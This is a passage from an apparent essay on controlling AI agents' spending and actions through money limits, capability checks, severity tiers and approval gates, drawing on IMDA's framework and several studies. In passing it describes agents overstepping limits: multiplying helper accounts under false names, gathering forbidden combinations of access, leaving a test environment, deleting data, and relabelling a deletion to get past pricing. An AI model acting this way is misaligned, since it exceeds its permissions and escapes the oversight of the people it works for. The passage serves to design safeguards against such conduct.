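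They also prove that staying within a budget, however small, doesn't guarantee safety. Suppose a company allows its agent one helper agent at a time, and the agent signs up for four free ones under four names. It has spent nothing, so it is within budget, but it has four times the help it was allowed. Some combinations of abilities are also dangerous. A company might let an agent read confidential data or publish on the web, but not both, and adding up prices won't show that the agent has acquired both abilities.

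The problem is easier to miss when a purchase is refunded. If an agent buys access to a service for $50, receives a key and cancels the order, the company gets its $50 back but the key may still work. The loss formula would treat the $50 as fully recoverable and give a loss of zero, unless D includes what someone could do with the key. In Zhu and Wang's design, a refund restores the money but doesn't make room for new access. Making room requires either proof that the old access no longer exists or a block on its use.

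Their software handles each purchase in six steps:

1. The agent proposes the purchase.
2. The software reserves the money.
3. The software sends the order.
4. The software holds whatever comes back where the agent can't use it.
5. The software asks the provider what the new resource can actually do.
6. The software activates the resource only if it fits the limits for the task, including everything the agent already has.

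In tests, a reference version accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The researchers wrote these sequences themselves, so the result shows that the rules work as intended but doesn't measure how often real agents acquire too much access. The design also relies on every purchase and later use going through the company's software, and on the provider reporting a resource's powers accurately. Parts of the idea are already in use. For instance, Amazon's cloud service requires one permission to start a server and another to give that server a particular role.

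An invoice agent could run into the same problem without buying a computer. Suppose it opens a free account on a supplier's website, with $20,000 of trade credit. The agent can now order goods without making a payment, and the clerk will see the invoice a month later, when the company already owes the money.

### Sorting actions by severity

Instead of pricing every action, a company can sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Singapore's framework takes this approach. IMDA suggests requiring a person's approval for:

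- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or doing something that may create a legal liability
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as using a system outside the agent's task
- anything the user chooses, such as purchases above a set amount

Only the last of these requires putting a price on the action. The first would cover Air Canada's promise, the second would cover both deletions, and the third should have caught the PocketOS agent when it left its test environment. But the list counts every payment as irreversible, so a company still needs to set an amount to decide which payments deserve attention.

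IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests into three tiers. The tier depends on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets and access requests, fall into the lowest tier, and the agent handles them without an engineer. For the next 30%, such as changes to the chart of accounts, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. It logs a confidence score for each action in the lowest tier, and a reviewer audits the log biweekly, but the score doesn't determine the tier.

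Dayos treats everything in the lowest tier as fully reversible, which seems too generous for passwords and access. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change it again after the next audit, but it can't undo what the impostor read or copied before then. Zhu and Wang's point about refunds applies here too, since revoking access doesn't reverse its earlier use.

Huang and Zhou describe an "approval gate" that classifies actions by reversibility and impact. It first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. Classes that are too broad make the gate stop harmless actions, such as deleting a temporary file, but classes that are too narrow leave someone with a long list of rules to keep up to date.

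*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, access to sensitive data and "blast radius", meaning how many people or departments a failure could affect. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest tier, so a low average can't hide a serious risk. For example, an agent with eleven 1s and one 3 averages only 1.17 but is still placed in the highest tier.

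The same feature makes ARC unsuitable for choosing between invoices. Full authority to carry out transactions scores 3, so an agent that can pay $5 is in the same tier as one that can pay $5 million. ARC can help a company decide how much testing and monitoring an agent needs, but the payment software needs another rule to decide which invoices the clerk should see.

### Putting a price on unpriced actions

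Supporters of money limits can fairly reply to these cases that a price can be useful without being accurate. If the limit is $500, a person has to approve deleting the company's database whether the company values it at $50,000 or $500,000. The company can write such prices into its software in advance, and an auditor can check them. The company can simply bar actions the agent never needs. The invented list below shows how this might work for an invoice agent.

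| Action | Price in the software | Basis for the price |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a supplier's bank details | $12,000 | A month of payments to that supplier |
| Promising a customer a refund | The refund | The company may have to honour the promise |
| Opening a trade account | $20,000 | The credit that comes with the account |
| Deleting a live database | Barred | The agent's work never requires it |

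This helps, for example, when an agent changes bank details. The change itself moves no money, and each later payment to the new account might be below $500. If the change is priced at $12,000, it goes to the clerk before any of those payments are made.

Rough prices work less well with the expected-loss rule. If losing the database is priced at $50,000, the agent would need 99.99% confidence to delete it without a $5 review, and at $500,000 it would need 99.999%. No company could observe enough deletions to confirm that the agent is right that often, so companies should require approval for such actions regardless of the agent's confidence.

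A price list also can't include actions that nobody thought of. IMDA proposes blocking new kinds of action by default until the company has a policy for them. This is practical for an invoice agent, which needs only a few tools. It is much harder for a coding agent that can run any command, because there may be dozens of ways to delete the same file. For such an agent, blocking its access to live data is probably more reliable than pricing each command.

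The software, not the agent, has to identify the action, because if the agent could label a deletion as routine cleaning, the price would again depend on the agent's judgement. The software may also be unable to determine what a storage volume contains, so it is safest to price every deletion as if the data were live. The company then pays for some needless reviews of empty test volumes, but at $5 each they cost little compared with a 30-hour outage.

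Prices are least helpful when the harm falls on someone outside the company. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses a $2,000 loan that would have earned it $100. If the bank counts only that $100 as the loss, its agent can skip a $5 review whenever it is at least 95% sure the refusal is correct, even if the applicant needed the money to keep a job. The recruitment company X0PA, another of IMDA's examples, has people approve shortlists and final hiring decisions without using a price. A bank could similarly require a person to confirm every refusal, whatever the size of the loan.
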